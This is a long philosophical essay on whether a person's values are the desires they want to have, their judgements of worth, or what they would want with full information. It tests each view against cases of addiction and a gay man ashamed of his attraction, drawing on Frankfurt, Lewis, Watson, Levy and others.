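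No pill exists that would simply remove an addicted person's craving, so people have to guess whether he would take one, partly from what he says about the craving. Even his choice to take it should not be treated as decisive evidence of his values, because a gay man in a hostile enough town might take a pill that removed his attraction to men.

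## The view that values are the desires we want to have

Someone who decides whether to take such a pill is deciding which desires he wants to have. Some philosophers think this decision is a better guide to his values than the strength of his craving or the number of cigarettes he has smoked. On their view, a man who buys heroin every day may not value it, because he doesn't want to want it.

The distinction comes from Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in the collection *Free Will*. Frankfurt wanted to know what makes a creature a person and what it is for a person's will to be free; he wasn't defining values. David Lewis later used desires about desires to define valuing, a further step that needs its own defence.

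### Frankfurt's orders of desire

Frankfurt uses "want" and "desire" interchangeably and very broadly. In his sense, a person can want something without feeling anything at the thought of it, without knowing that they want it, or while believing that they don't. So Frankfurt's desires don't have to involve the longing that Wentworth looks for.

Many first-order desires never lead to action because other desires are stronger. Frankfurt calls the desire that does lead to action the person's will. If a man firmly intends to go home after work but ends up in a bar instead, his will was the desire to drink.

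Frankfurt thinks other animals want things, and some may even make decisions, but only humans seem to have second-order desires, such as wanting to have different desires.

One of his examples is a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics. The physician thinks he could help his patients more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to have a desire for the drug. He wants a real desire, one that inclines him to take the drug, and not just the sensations that go with it. But he has no wish to take the drug, and he may make sure beforehand that he can't get any.

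Other people want a particular desire to be the one they act on. Frankfurt imagines a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him to act. This man must already have some desire to concentrate. If he spends the afternoon reading about football, he hasn't acted on the desire he wanted to act on. Frankfurt calls wanting to be moved by a particular desire a second-order volition, and thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

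He calls a creature without them a "wanton". He includes all non-human animals that have desires, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton may put off a pleasure and plan carefully how to get it, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

### The unwilling, wanton and willing addicts

Frankfurt then describes three addicts whose addictions have the same physical basis and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always gives in. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Both desires are literally his, but by siding with the desire to refrain, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the desire to take the drug. Frankfurt thinks this is why the man can sensibly claim that a force other than his own makes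 him take it.

The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires and may show some ingenuity in getting the drug. But he never thinks to ask which desire he wants to act on. He will be partly dissatisfied whichever one prevails, but he can't win or lose the struggle because he has no stake in it.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would do what he could to bring it back. Frankfurt says his will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not. But he takes the drug of his own free will, since he wants the craving to move him, and he may be morally responsible for taking it.

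Few real addictions are as irresistible as the ones in Frankfurt's examples. This matters more for his conclusions about freedom than for any conclusions about values, because a man who resists his craving three days out of five can hate it as much as one who never resists.

The unwilling addict's conflict is real. The philosopher Flanagan describes it from his own life in *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?* He wanted not to use, and sincerely said so to himself, his family and his doctors, but he kept using.

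### Lewis's definition of valuing

*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Lewis, 1989) proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, as part of a larger theory about what makes things valuable. Lewis's summary of the paper (2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which mostly involve knowing and imagining the thing fully. This definition is empty without an account of valuing, and it would be circular if valuing something were simply believing that it is a value.

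Lewis therefore looks to desire, but he doesn't think plain desire is enough. He gives the example of a thoughtful man with an addiction, who desires his drugged euphoria but may hate himself for desiring it, even apart from its drawbacks and dangers. The man doesn't currently desire ordinary sober consciousness, but he wants to desire it. Lewis concludes that the man values the sobriety he desires to desire, and doesn't value the high.

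One could also ask what the man desires to desire to desire. A good reason for stopping at the second order is that a third-order desire is naturally described as wanting to value something. Suppose a man has no interest in opera and no wish to acquire one. After dinner with friends who love opera, he wishes he wanted to enjoy it. On Lewis's definition, he wishes he valued opera. If a third-order desire were enough for valuing, he would value it already, and there would be no difference between valuing something and wishing that one did.

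Lewis's definition gives a clear answer for each of Frankfurt's characters, though the answer for the physician is wrong.

| | Desires the drug | Desires to desire it | Wants to act on that desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | No | Yes | No |
| Unwilling addict | Yes | No | No |
| Wanton addict | Yes | No | No |
| Willing addict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bare definition wrongly implies that the physician values the drug, because he wants to desire it. He actually values understanding his patients. One repair is to require a second-order volition, which is a desire that another desire lead one to act. The physician lacks this, since he doesn't want to act on the craving. Another repair is to count only desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. Under this second repair, a heroin user who wants to want sobriety only because his wife will otherwise leave him would value his marriage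 and not sobriety, which seems about right.

In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, and he says that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. This does not undermine his account of persons, since capricious people are still persons. It is more of a problem for a definition of values based on volitions, because a value is supposed to be something that a person treats as important fairly consistently.

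The definition also implies that wantons value nothing. This is easier to accept about a baby or a dog than about a devoted father who has never asked himself whether he wants to want his children to be happy. But Frankfurt doesn't think second-order volitions require much reflection. He observes that some people are kind when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort. The father probably wants to go on caring about his children, and he would notice this desire if a doctor offered him a drug that might make him indifferent to them.

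### Whether a desire about a desire has more authority

If a person wants heroin and also wants not to want it, Lewis's definition implies that the second-order desire determines what he values. In "Free Agency", a 1975 paper that Watson included in the same collection, Watson asks why it should. He argues that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person could also be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them wins.

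If a second-order desire gets its authority from a third-order desire that supports it, we can ask where the third-order desire gets its own authority. Imagine a gay man who wants not to be attracted to men, but who also wishes he could stop wanting to change because the struggle has worn him out. His second-order desire opposes his attraction, while his third-order desire gives it some support. By Lewis's definition, he doesn't value love between men but wishes he valued it. That state of mind is possible, but it seems odd to let his second-order desire determine what he values when he would gladly be rid of that desire.

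The blog post *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) raises a different puzzle. Presumably the unwilling addict wishes to be rid of his craving because he wants to be healthy and the craving gets in the way. But by the same reasoning, he should also wish to be rid of his desire for health, because it gets in the way of his heroin use. If his desire for heroin has a strength of 9 and his desire for health has a strength of 6, his wish to stop caring about his health should be stronger than his wish to lose the craving. Yet people who hate their addiction hardly ever wish they cared less about their health.

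One answer is that the strengths vary. On a calm morning, the man's desire for heroin may have fallen to 3 while his desire for health is still at 6, and he forms his second-order desire then. But his second-order desires may reverse by the evening, and a defender of this answer has to explain why the ones he had in the morning count. Another answer is that he believes health is more important, however strongly he craves heroin. But then the belief explains what he values, and the second-order desire merely follows from it. This is close to Watson's own view that people's values depend on what they judge to be worth pursuing.

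Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop someone from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought a person could also stop without being arbitrary, by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. If a man wholly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this doesn't arise.

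Watson finds this reply either lame or damaging to the view. If a decisive commitment only means that the person refuses to move to a higher order of desire, the refusal is arbitrary. If it means something more, the commitment gives the desire its special status, and the order of the desire is irrelevant. People could then commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson thinks they usually do, since they tend to ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires they would like to act on. Flanagan's description of his addiction fits this, because he reports wanting not to use, which is a desire about an action.

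Norris (2010) makes a similar complaint in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*. He thinks that Frankfurt's way of ending the regress is makeshift, and that Frankfurt never explains why a higher-order volition should bind the desires below it.

### Decision, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt came to agree that a desire doesn't have authority just because it is of a higher order. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) traces two later attempts to explain what else it needs.

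In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt argues that a person makes a desire fully his own by deciding in favour of it without reservation. He compares this to checking a sum. A person could repeat the calculation to check it, then check it again, and so on for ever. At some point he accepts the answer without reservation, because he believes that any further accurate check would confirm it. Stopping there isn't arbitrary, since he has no remaining doubt or conflict. Likewise, once someone decides in favour of a desire in this way, it is no longer something that merely happens in him, as a muscle spasm does.

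The comparison with arithmetic is helpful, but it also reveals two problems. First, someone who has learned to carry digits wrongly will get the same wrong answer every time he checks, and be sure of it. A gay man who checks his decision to reject his attraction against the teaching that led him to reject it may be in the same position. Second, a sum has a correct answer, but if the man's decision is what makes a desire his own, it is unclear whether there is anything for him to get wrong.

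Rostbøll takes another objection from the philosopher Michael Bratman, that people can make decisions they don't identify with. A heroin user might decide at a New Year's Eve party to quit, but by the next afternoon regard the decision as a passing impulse and not really his own.

Frankfurt then replaced decision with satisfaction. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he says that people are wholehearted about a desire when they are satisfied that it, rather than a conflicting desire, should help determine what they think, feel and do. Being satisfied means having no interest in making changes. This stops the regress because it doesn't involve a further decision, judgement or desire that could be questioned in turn.

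But Rostbøll points out that having no interest in changing one's will is very like being a wanton. Frankfurt could reply that the satisfied person endorses some desires over others, while a wanton endorses none. This is a real difference, but it doesn't explain how the person came to be satisfied with the endorsement. Rostbøll thinks satisfaction can't be enough for freedom if it merely happens to people, so he would want to know how they arrived at it. The same goes for values. Someone who has tried and failed for 20 years to quit heroin may lose interest in changing because he is exhausted, and could easily be mistaken for someone who is content.

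In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) held that when we take ourselves seriously, we aren't prepared to accept ourselves "just as we come" and want our feelings and choices to make sense. This is closer to his early picture of a person as someone who evaluates their own desires than to the idea that having no interest in change is enough.

Requiring wholeheartedness also excludes many people with addiction. Rostbøll reports that, for Frankfurt, an ambivalent person has no position with which he identifies, so there is no truth about where he stands. A smoker who wants to quit most days, but on other days wants to be left alone to enjoy his cigarettes, would have no settled values about smoking. That may be an accurate description of him, but it doesn't do much to help his wife decide whether to hide the cigarettes.

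Frankfurt treats this kind of division as a failing. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* disputes this, using cases in which people are better off for being ambivalent. The gay man may be such a case. If he can't yet accept his attraction, he is probably better off being torn about it than rejecting it wholeheartedly, because while he is torn he may still change his mind.

### Second-order desires that come from shame

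In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson considers the citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from infancy to be content with their place. They may well want to have the desires they have, and act on them without conflict. Frankfurt's hierarchy can explain what is wrong with a compulsive desire that a person rejects, but it is less helpful when someone else has caused the person to approve of the desire. Watson admits that his own theory has the same problem.

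This would not have troubled Frankfurt much. He thought a person's will could be free even if someone else was responsible for its being free. Similarly, he says that if another person had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He may be right about responsibility, but as an account of values, his view again lets a society shame a man out of one of his values.

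Like the heroin user, the gay man in the LessWrong comment hates his desire and wants to be rid of it. If values are the desires people want to have, and both men are right about what they want, then the heroin user doesn't value heroin and the gay man doesn't value love or sex with men. This definition distinguishes the heroin user from a man who loves heroin, but it still treats the heroin user's desire and the gay man's desire alike, as Wentworth's definition did by counting both as values.

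The commenter answered that the gay man is wrong about what he wants to want. Frankfurt allows for this, since he says that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as easily as about their first-order ones. The gay man may believe he wants to stop being attracted to men when he really wants his family to stop despising him. He may also have learned that a decent man in his position would want to change, and mistaken his agreement for a wish of his own. Either mistake seems quite likely. But the definition doesn't imply that he has made one, and some men in his position will have made neither. They sincerely want to be rid of their attraction, so a supporter of the definition has to accept that they don't value it.

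Disqualifying second-order desires that come from shame, as a supporter might try to do, would rule out too much. A man who loses his temper with his children and wants to be rid of the urge to hit them may have learned from other people to be ashamed of it, and few would conclude that he doesn't value being gentle. The heroin user's hatred of his habit may have begun with the look on his mother's face when she visited him in hospital. Nearly everyone's second-order desires come partly from other people. The supporter needs to distinguish teaching that helps a man see what he cares about from pressure that only makes him afraid or disgusted, and can't do that by the order of the man's desires.

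### Whether the willing addict values the drug

If valuing something means desiring to desire it, the willing addict values the drug. Some people will take this as proof that the definition is wrong, since it seems to count a ruinous habit among his values.

It is easier to accept once one sees why such a person might want his desire. *Alone in a Cage with Cocaine* (Public Seminar, 2026), an extract from Pickard's book, discusses people who identify as addicts and whose drug use is central to their lives and to who they are. Pickard argues that this identity, like any other, can be a source of value. If a man like this lost the craving, he would lose part of his identity as well as a pleasure. He would refuse the pill that removes it, and he might be offended by the offer.

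A willing addict craves a drug and is glad that he does. To claim that he doesn't value the drug, an observer would need evidence other than his choices, his cravings and his attitude towards them. Foddy and Savulescu warn that observers can easily substitute their own opinion of drugs for that evidence. Like the willing addict, a gay man who is glad to be gay wants to have the desires he has.

People can value what harms them, so it isn't a fault in the definition that the willing addict values the drug. There are still two reasons for caution about real people who resemble him. First, Pickard notes that someone may hide from himself some of the harm drug use has done him, to keep up his identity as an addict, so he might not endorse the desire if he faced that harm. Second, the drug may have helped to produce his approval of it. Frankfurt stipulates that the willing addict is delighted,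 but doesn't say whether he was delighted at the prospect before he first took the drug or only afterwards.

### Sripada's defence of Frankfurt

Frankfurt's addicts have remained useful to philosophers because two theories of moral responsibility that usually lead to the same judgments lead to different ones in this case. On one theory, people are responsible for what they can control, and on the other, for what expresses their self. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that neither addict controls his drug use, so a theory based on control should treat them alike. But only the willing addict expresses his self by taking the drug. Frankfurt judged the willing addict responsible and the unwilling addict not responsible, and Sripada defends both judgments.

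His defence relies on a different idea of the self from Frankfurt's. In a companion paper, Sripada argues that a person's deep self consists of cares, a distinctive kind of favourable attitude. Cares aren't judgements about what is good, and an action can express a care even if the person neither reflects on the action nor endorses it. This is how Sripada explains why people can be responsible for things they do spontaneously, out of character or through weakness of will. This account avoids the regress because a care doesn't get its authority from a higher-order desire. It also fits the case of the devoted father, who cares about his children whether or not he has ever thought about it.

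In *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, McConnell accepts that this might give the right answers about Frankfurt's two characters, but thinks it gives the wrong ones about real people. On Sripada's theory, people are responsible for actions motivated by something they care about, and not for actions that come solely from other desires. McConnell argues that people who are struggling to recover would then be responsible for their relapses, which he finds counterintuitive. A man may relapse partly because he craves heroin and partly because he misses his oldest friends, who are using it. He cares about his friends, so the relapse doesn't come solely from the craving.

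How much this matters depends on whether one is interested in blame or in values. If the man relapsed partly to be with his friends, blaming him may be harsh, but learning that he values them is informative, though it doesn't follow that he values heroin.

*Craving and Control* (2023), a reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, excuses people with addiction more readily. It argues that two things together keep them from being responsible: their craving isn't integrated into them as persons in a way that would make them responsible, and they don't have enough control over what they do. On this view, a person might not own a craving even if he doesn't actively oppose it, because it has too little to do with the rest of him.

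Defining a person's values as his cares handles the case of the gay man better than Lewis's definition does. He may love another man, worry when he is late home and grieve if he leaves, and wishing that he felt nothing doesn't stop him from caring. The heroin user is the difficult case, because he is frightened when his supply runs low and overjoyed when the dealer answers the phone, and these look like the feelings of someone who cares about heroin. If we say that he doesn't really care about it, because people who care about something normally don't want to stop, we are again relying on a desire about a desire. By the same test, a gay man who wants to stop loving men wouldn't really care about the man he loves.

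## The view that values are judgements about what is good

Another way to find out whether the heroin user values heroin is to ask what he thinks is worth having. In *People are dying because we misunderstand how those with addiction think*, the philosopher de Kenessey (2018) describes a father who fails to collect his children from school because he is at home injecting heroin. De Kenessey thinks the father need not care more about heroin than about his children, nor have deceived himself about the consequences. One of these would have to be true if people's actions always showed what they care about. If someone asked the father what he really cares about, he would say that he wants to get sober and look after his children, and de Kenessey would trust this answer over his behaviour.

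On this view, to value something is to judge it good or worth pursuing. Watson set out the best-known modern version in his 1975 paper "Free Agency".

### Watson's two systems

Watson starts from a disagreement between Plato and David Hume. Hume thought that people use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but that their wants come from elsewhere. Plato thought that people also use reason to judge what is good, and that judging something good already gives them some motivation to pursue it. In decision theory, a person gives each possible outcome a number for how good it would be, then chooses the action with the best expected result. In these terms, Hume's view is that people use reason only to do the arithmetic, while Plato's is that they also use it to choose the numbers.

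Watson sides with Plato. He distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that lead him to judge what is best, all things considered, from his motivational system, which is whatever moves him to act. The two overlap a good deal, since it would be hard to believe that someone held a value that never moved him. But hunger, anger and lust can move people regardless of what they think is good. When a person acts on such a desire against his judgement, he acts intentionally but not freely, because his own will has kept him from what he most values.

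The father may think that a heroin high is worth something, though far less than his children are, and want it more strongly than he thinks it deserves. People can also want things they think have no worth. Watson gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in the injury, rather than a small value that other things outweigh.

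This account classifies Frankfurt's addicts by what they think of the drug, not of their craving. The unwilling addict presumably judges that the drug isn't worth taking, so he doesn't value it. The wanton addict has no values if he never judges anything worth doing, as Watson thinks is true of non-human animals. The willing addict values the drug if he thinks it is worth taking. His delight in the craving doesn't quite establish this, because people can delight in a pastime they consider worthless. The physician who wants to feel a craving was a problem for Lewis's definition, but is easy to classify here because he thinks understanding his patients is worthwhile and has never thought narcotics worth taking.

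A person can value something they have an appetite for. Watson points out that people value eating and sex partly because they have appetites for them, and that most would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced meals. The gay man can value sex with men in the same way, but only if he judges it worthwhile. Watson imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compares him with a man who has decided that celibacy would be the more fulfilling life. Only the second thinks he is giving up something good. If the gay man resembles the first, he doesn't value love or sex with men.

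But the gay man's shame alone doesn't show that he resembles him. Watson notes that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that feel like values but aren't. Someone who learned as a child that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after concluding there is no good reason to stay married. The gay man's shame may likewise have outlasted his belief that he is doing wrong. This explanation works only if he has stopped believing it, and many men in his position haven't.

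### Desires that persist whatever a person believes

Watson's account depends on people being strongly drawn to things they think worthless, and research on craving supports this. Holton and Berridge contrast cravings with desires that depend on beliefs, which Dill and Holton (2014) call cognitive desires in *The Addict in Us all*. The desire for a garlic peeler, for example, goes away once a person learns that it doesn't work. But a craving for a drug can persist even when the person believes the drug is nasty, harmful and worthless.

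To explain how, Holton and Berridge imagine a creature that has to find out which foods to pursue. It could form beliefs about which foods are good for it and then want those foods. But it could also do without the beliefs, and adjust its desire for each food directly according to how good each sample was. If the first *n* samples had an average goodness of *m*, and the next has a goodness of *V*, the new average is:

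m + (V − m) / (n + 1)

Suppose four berries had an average goodness of 5 and the fifth has a goodness of 10. The average rises to 6, and the creature's desire for berries rises with it. Holton and Berridge think dopamine makes this adjustment in people and rats. An addictive drug raises dopamine artificially, so the desire grows as if the drug had been much better than it was. Since this desire never depended on a belief that the drug was good, learning that the drug is ruinous doesn't remove the desire.

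Some of their evidence comes from experiments by Cindy Wyvell. She taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a sound with free sugar. She then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the brains of some of the rats. Without the sound, these rats pressed the lever no more than the others, which suggests they didn't expect the sugar to be better. When the sound came on, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than undrugged rats that heard it. The effect stopped when the sound stopped. The rats' beliefs about sugar are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

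Applying this to people takes a further step, since rats presumably don't judge what is worth pursuing in Watson's sense. Dill and Holton argue that the same system best explains why people crave drugs that they know are destroying everything they hold dear. That is plausible, but it shows only that desire and judgement can diverge, not that judgement is the better guide to values. Dill and Holton also think that ordinary appetites, including sexual ones, can persist whatever a person believes, so persistence doesn't distinguish the craving from the gay man's attraction to men.

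### Judgement shift

Craving may also change what a person judges to be good. In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson noticed that some desires "colour" a person's evaluations while they last, and admitted that this makes the person's values harder to identify. "Disordered Appetites" (1999) gives the idea more weight and describes addictions as acquired appetites. Dill and Holton quote Watson's remark that someone defeated by appetite is "more like a collaborationist than an unsuccessful freedom fighter", meaning that he sides with the craving rather than being overpowered by it. According to Metapsychology's review of his collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, Watson still resisted treating addiction as mainly a cognitive problem. But if a person sides with a craving completely, his judgement and his motivation agree when he takes the drug, and the account in "Free Agency" seems to imply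 that he values it.

Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, argues that this kind of judgement shift is typical of addiction. A person may sincerely judge most of the time that he shouldn't use, then judge that using is best, at least on this occasion, and later change back. Levy argues partly from behaviour. An irresistible urge might explain injecting heroin, but he doubts that it could explain all the planning it often takes to get it. The same people also put a lot of time and energy into avoiding drugs. He concludes that they hold both judgements, but at different times.

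Levy's explanation uses the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its prediction errors, either by prompting the person to act or by revising the person's beliefs. When a man who has decided to abstain sees a drug cue, his dopamine system responds as though things were suddenly much better than expected. He usually can't remove this error quickly by acting, but he can remove it by returning to the belief that the drug is worth taking, which he held when he first enjoyed it. Once he has used the drug, or has been away from the cue for long enough, this belief no longer fits what he notices, and his judgement that he should abstain returns. Levy compares this to certain delusions, in which a patient may adopt a bizarre belief because it accounts for a bizarre experience.

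Levy concedes that this is speculative, and *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?* advises against citing the mechanism in court until there is much more evidence. He mostly treats dopamine as a signal of prediction error, which Berridge disputes. Levy replies that even if dopamine only motivates people, it could motivate them to get rid of an error by changing their minds.

The evidence that strong desires affect judgement is better than the evidence for Levy's explanation of how they do it. Dill and Holton describe an experiment in which sexually aroused men were more willing than other men to say they would act immorally to get sex, such as by slipping a woman a drug. They also cite the patients who put a higher price on a future dose of buprenorphine while they were craving.

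Dill and Holton think craving does this by directing attention. Suppose a woman with an alcohol addiction is deciding whether to have another drink at dinner with a client. She will probably judge that she should have one if she thinks about the taste of gin, but order soda water if she thinks about losing the client. In one study they cite, a 50-minute lesson in mindful eating made obese participants more willing to wait for a larger portion of food, while a video about nutrition did not. This fits their explanation because mindfulness trains attention, but the study concerned food, not drugs.

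Levy also relies on research into ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. In one study, depleted people chose tempting things even when delivery was days away, which is hard to explain as a momentary urge. In another, depleted people were more easily persuaded by weak arguments. But two large replication projects, published in 2016 and 2021, found little or no ego depletion effect, so this evidence is now much weaker than it looked in 2014.

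Some people say that their judgement doesn't shift at all. De Kenessey quotes someone who would drive to buy drugs while telling himself, "You don't want to do this!" *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* argues against Levy that many people with addiction report knowing, as they act, that what they are doing is wrong. Levy replies that people can be mistaken about their own states of mind. That is true, but if he dismisses these reports, it is hard to see what would count as evidence that a person's judgement hadn't shifted. A better reply is that someone can know that an act is wrong and still judge it worth doing. But the driver's words suggest that his judgement stayed the same. Judgement probably shifts in some relapses and not in others.

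### Whether the more stable judgement counts

Suppose a man's judgement does shift. At noon he thinks heroin isn't worth taking, at six he thinks it is, and by midnight he regrets having taken it. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends he would state in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", which favours the judgement at noon.

Levy also distrusts the judgement at six because the man has learned nothing new, having already known what he would get from heroin. But he may have learned nothing new by midnight either, since he already knew how heroin harms him. Levy's stronger reason is that the drug has distorted the system the man uses to estimate what things are worth. If so, his judgement at six is less reliable, but that conclusion depends on a standard for how the system should work, not just on what the man judges.

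On Levy's account, how long he holds each judgement depends heavily on where he is. If he lives above his dealer, he may judge for ten of his 16 waking hours that heroin is worth taking. If he moves to his sister's farm, that may fall to one hour. So if we went by whichever judgement he holds for longer, we would have to say that the move had reversed his values, when it has probably made it easier for him to live by them.

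The gay man's judgement may shift in the same way. Suppose that on Saturday night, with a man he loves, he thinks that what they have is good. On Sunday morning he thinks it is a sin, as he has on nearly every other day since he was 12, and wishes he had been more careful to avoid temptation. His favourable judgement lasts only as long as his desire is strong, and he regrets it in cooler moments, which is how Watson describes an evaluation coloured by desire. Watson's test and the count of hours would therefore both favour Sunday's judgement.

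Stability is still useful evidence. We learn more about a man from a resolution he has renewed for years than from one he has made once. But people can hold a judgement for decades because they have never felt able to question it.

### Huckleberry Finn

Even a judgement that never shifts may be a poor guide to what a person values. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has been taught that helping Jim escape is stealing from Jim's owner, and his conscience torments him. He sets out to report Jim. Two men hunting for runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't bring himself to, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

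If people's values are their judgements about what they ought to do, Huck seems to value returning Jim to slavery, and his loyalty to Jim is a failure to live up to his values. Few readers would describe him that way.

In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses Huck's case to argue that sympathy can be a better guide than a person's moral principles. Huck can give reasons for turning Jim in, but has only his feelings to set against them. Bennett contrasts him with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who also had bad principles but followed them in spite of whatever sympathy he felt. Because sympathy can fail people too, Bennett thinks they should keep their principles but test them against their sympathies and be ready to revise them.

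Bennett's argument is about how people should act, and a defender of the judgement view could accept it and say that Huck has bad values and good feelings. Nomy Arpaly's use of the case in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) is harder for that view to accommodate. She argues that Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself after their time together on the raft, although he has never put this into words. So he helps Jim not just from squeamishness about turning him in, but for the reason that makes helping him right, even though he believes it is wrong. On her account, his action shows more about what he cares about than his judgement does.

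The gay man could be like Huck. He may judge love between men to be wicked because everyone around him does, yet respond every day to the kindness and humour of the man he loves. But a heroin user could also claim to be like Huck, because his craving shows what he cares about better than his judgement does. Arpaly could answer that Huck is responding to a good reason, whereas a craving set off by a street corner isn't a response to any reason for taking heroin. This is a good answer for cravings set off by such cues, but it is less convincing for someone who takes heroin because nothing else eases his grief, since relief from grief is a reason, though perhaps not a good enough one.

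A defender of the judgement view can question whether Huck judges that he ought to report Jim. Huck may only be repeating what he has heard, and his guilt may come from his upbringing, as with Watson's person who still recoils from divorce. But Huck later decides to help Jim even though he expects to go to hell for it, so he seems to believe what he was taught.

A more promising reply separates what Huck thinks is morally right from what he thinks is worth doing. Watson's theory concerns judgements about what to do all things considered, and people can judge that something is worth doing even though it is wrong. Huck may well be making such a judgement when he accepts hell for Jim's sake. The gay man may similarly think that his love is sinful but still worth having, and if so, he values it. This reply works less well for the scene in the canoe, where Huck seems to make no judgement in Jim's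 favour. It also doesn't help with a gay man who judges, all things considered, that his love is worthless. A defender of the theory has to say that such a man may care about his partner but doesn't value their relationship. That is consistent, but it makes the man's values a poor guide for anyone who wants to help him get what matters to him.

### Addiction as misvaluing

Some philosophers think that part of being addicted to something is misvaluing it. One argument is that clinical criteria do not clearly separate addictions from appetites or from the passions that guide people's lives, such as parenting or a serious hobby. A mother may think about her baby constantly, give up her friends and hobbies, and carry on although she is exhausted. According to this argument, a person with an addiction differs from her because he misvalues the drug. He also tends to act impulsively, which reinforces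 the mistake. This would explain why evidence of harm so often fails to change his behaviour.

The proposal fits people who insist that their drug use is worth the harm it does them. It fits the unwilling addict less well, since he already judges that the drug isn't worth taking. Saying that he misvalues it by acting as if it were worth taking would make "misvaluing" a description of what moves him rather than what he judges.

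A valuation can be mistaken only if there is a correct one, which the person's own standards might determine. *Addiction and Moralization* describes Flanagan's account of addiction as a "twin normative failure", in which a person loses control over a drug and is ashamed both of this and of failing to live up to standards for a good life that he himself accepts. But a person's own standards don't show that Maté's patient Jake was mistaken, if he really accepted a life organised around cocaine. They would also count against a gay man who accepts celibacy as his standard and keeps failing to meet it.

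Jake doesn't misvalue cocaine by his own standards, so the proposal needs a standard that doesn't depend on what he accepts. The obvious candidate is what is actually good for him. One can then agree with Pickard that Jake values cocaine above his family but shouldn't. If the gay man values his partner above his neighbours' approval, they would say that he is wrong too. Someone who disagrees with them has to argue that the relationship is good for him, not just report what he or his neighbours judge.

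## The view that values are what we would want with full information

One way to make that argument is to ask what the gay man would want if he had the facts right. Perhaps he believes that men who love men always end up alone, or that marrying a woman would cure him. If he learned that neither is true and thought it over calmly, he might want the relationship his neighbours condemn. On this view, what he would want then is a better guide to his values than what he feels, does or believes now.

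People already judge some desires by what the person would want with full information. In an article on LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water, when it contains bleach. A friend who knocked the glass away wouldn't frustrate anything the person cared about. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, thinks such theories also appeal because they tie a person's good to that person's own motivations. If something had no connection to what could ever motivate a person, it would be hard to explain why that person should take an interest in it.

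Most philosophers who developed this idea were defining what is good for people or what they have reason to do, so using it to define values extends it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love the taste if he tried it. Eating some would probably benefit him, but it sounds odd to say that he already values it. Informed desire may therefore work better for testing what people already seem to value than for discovering values they have never shown signs of.

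### Four versions of the idea

Suppose a man called Tom has injected heroin several times a day for six years. He wishes he could stop, and has twice stopped abruptly and gone back within a week. He thinks methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin, would be pointless because he would still be dependent on something. Philosophers have described the conditions for an informed desire in different ways, and four of the best-known definitions are:

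- Richard Brandt: a desire is rational if it would survive, or result from, repeated and vivid thought about the relevant facts.
- Peter Railton: something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want or pursue it.
- Michael Smith: people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would advise them to do in their actual circumstances.
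- David Lewis: something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) describes how the patient relies on the science of the day, publicly available evidence and logic, and repeatedly pictures each fact that could affect what he wants, without anyone telling him what he ought to want. Tom might think every morning about how few hours each dose keeps him well, what has happened to the veins in his arm, and how his daughter looked when she found him unconscious. Brandt would call Tom's desire for heroin irrational if it faded and rational if it remained, however much Tom disliked having it.

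Using only the science of the day makes the procedure easier to carry out, but it has odd results. Around 1900, Bayer sold heroin as a cough medicine, and some doctors thought it less addictive than morphine. A patient's desire for heroin might have passed Brandt's test then, and a desire for the same drug might have failed it a few decades later. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong review of this literature, quotes Loeb's complaint that this limit makes a person's good implausibly relative.

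Railton's 1986 paper, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of him who knew everything about his body and circumstances would want him to want clear fluids. Railton doesn't require Lonnie to stop craving milk once he learns this. Tom's informed self could likewise want him to want treatment, even if no fact would stop Tom from craving heroin.

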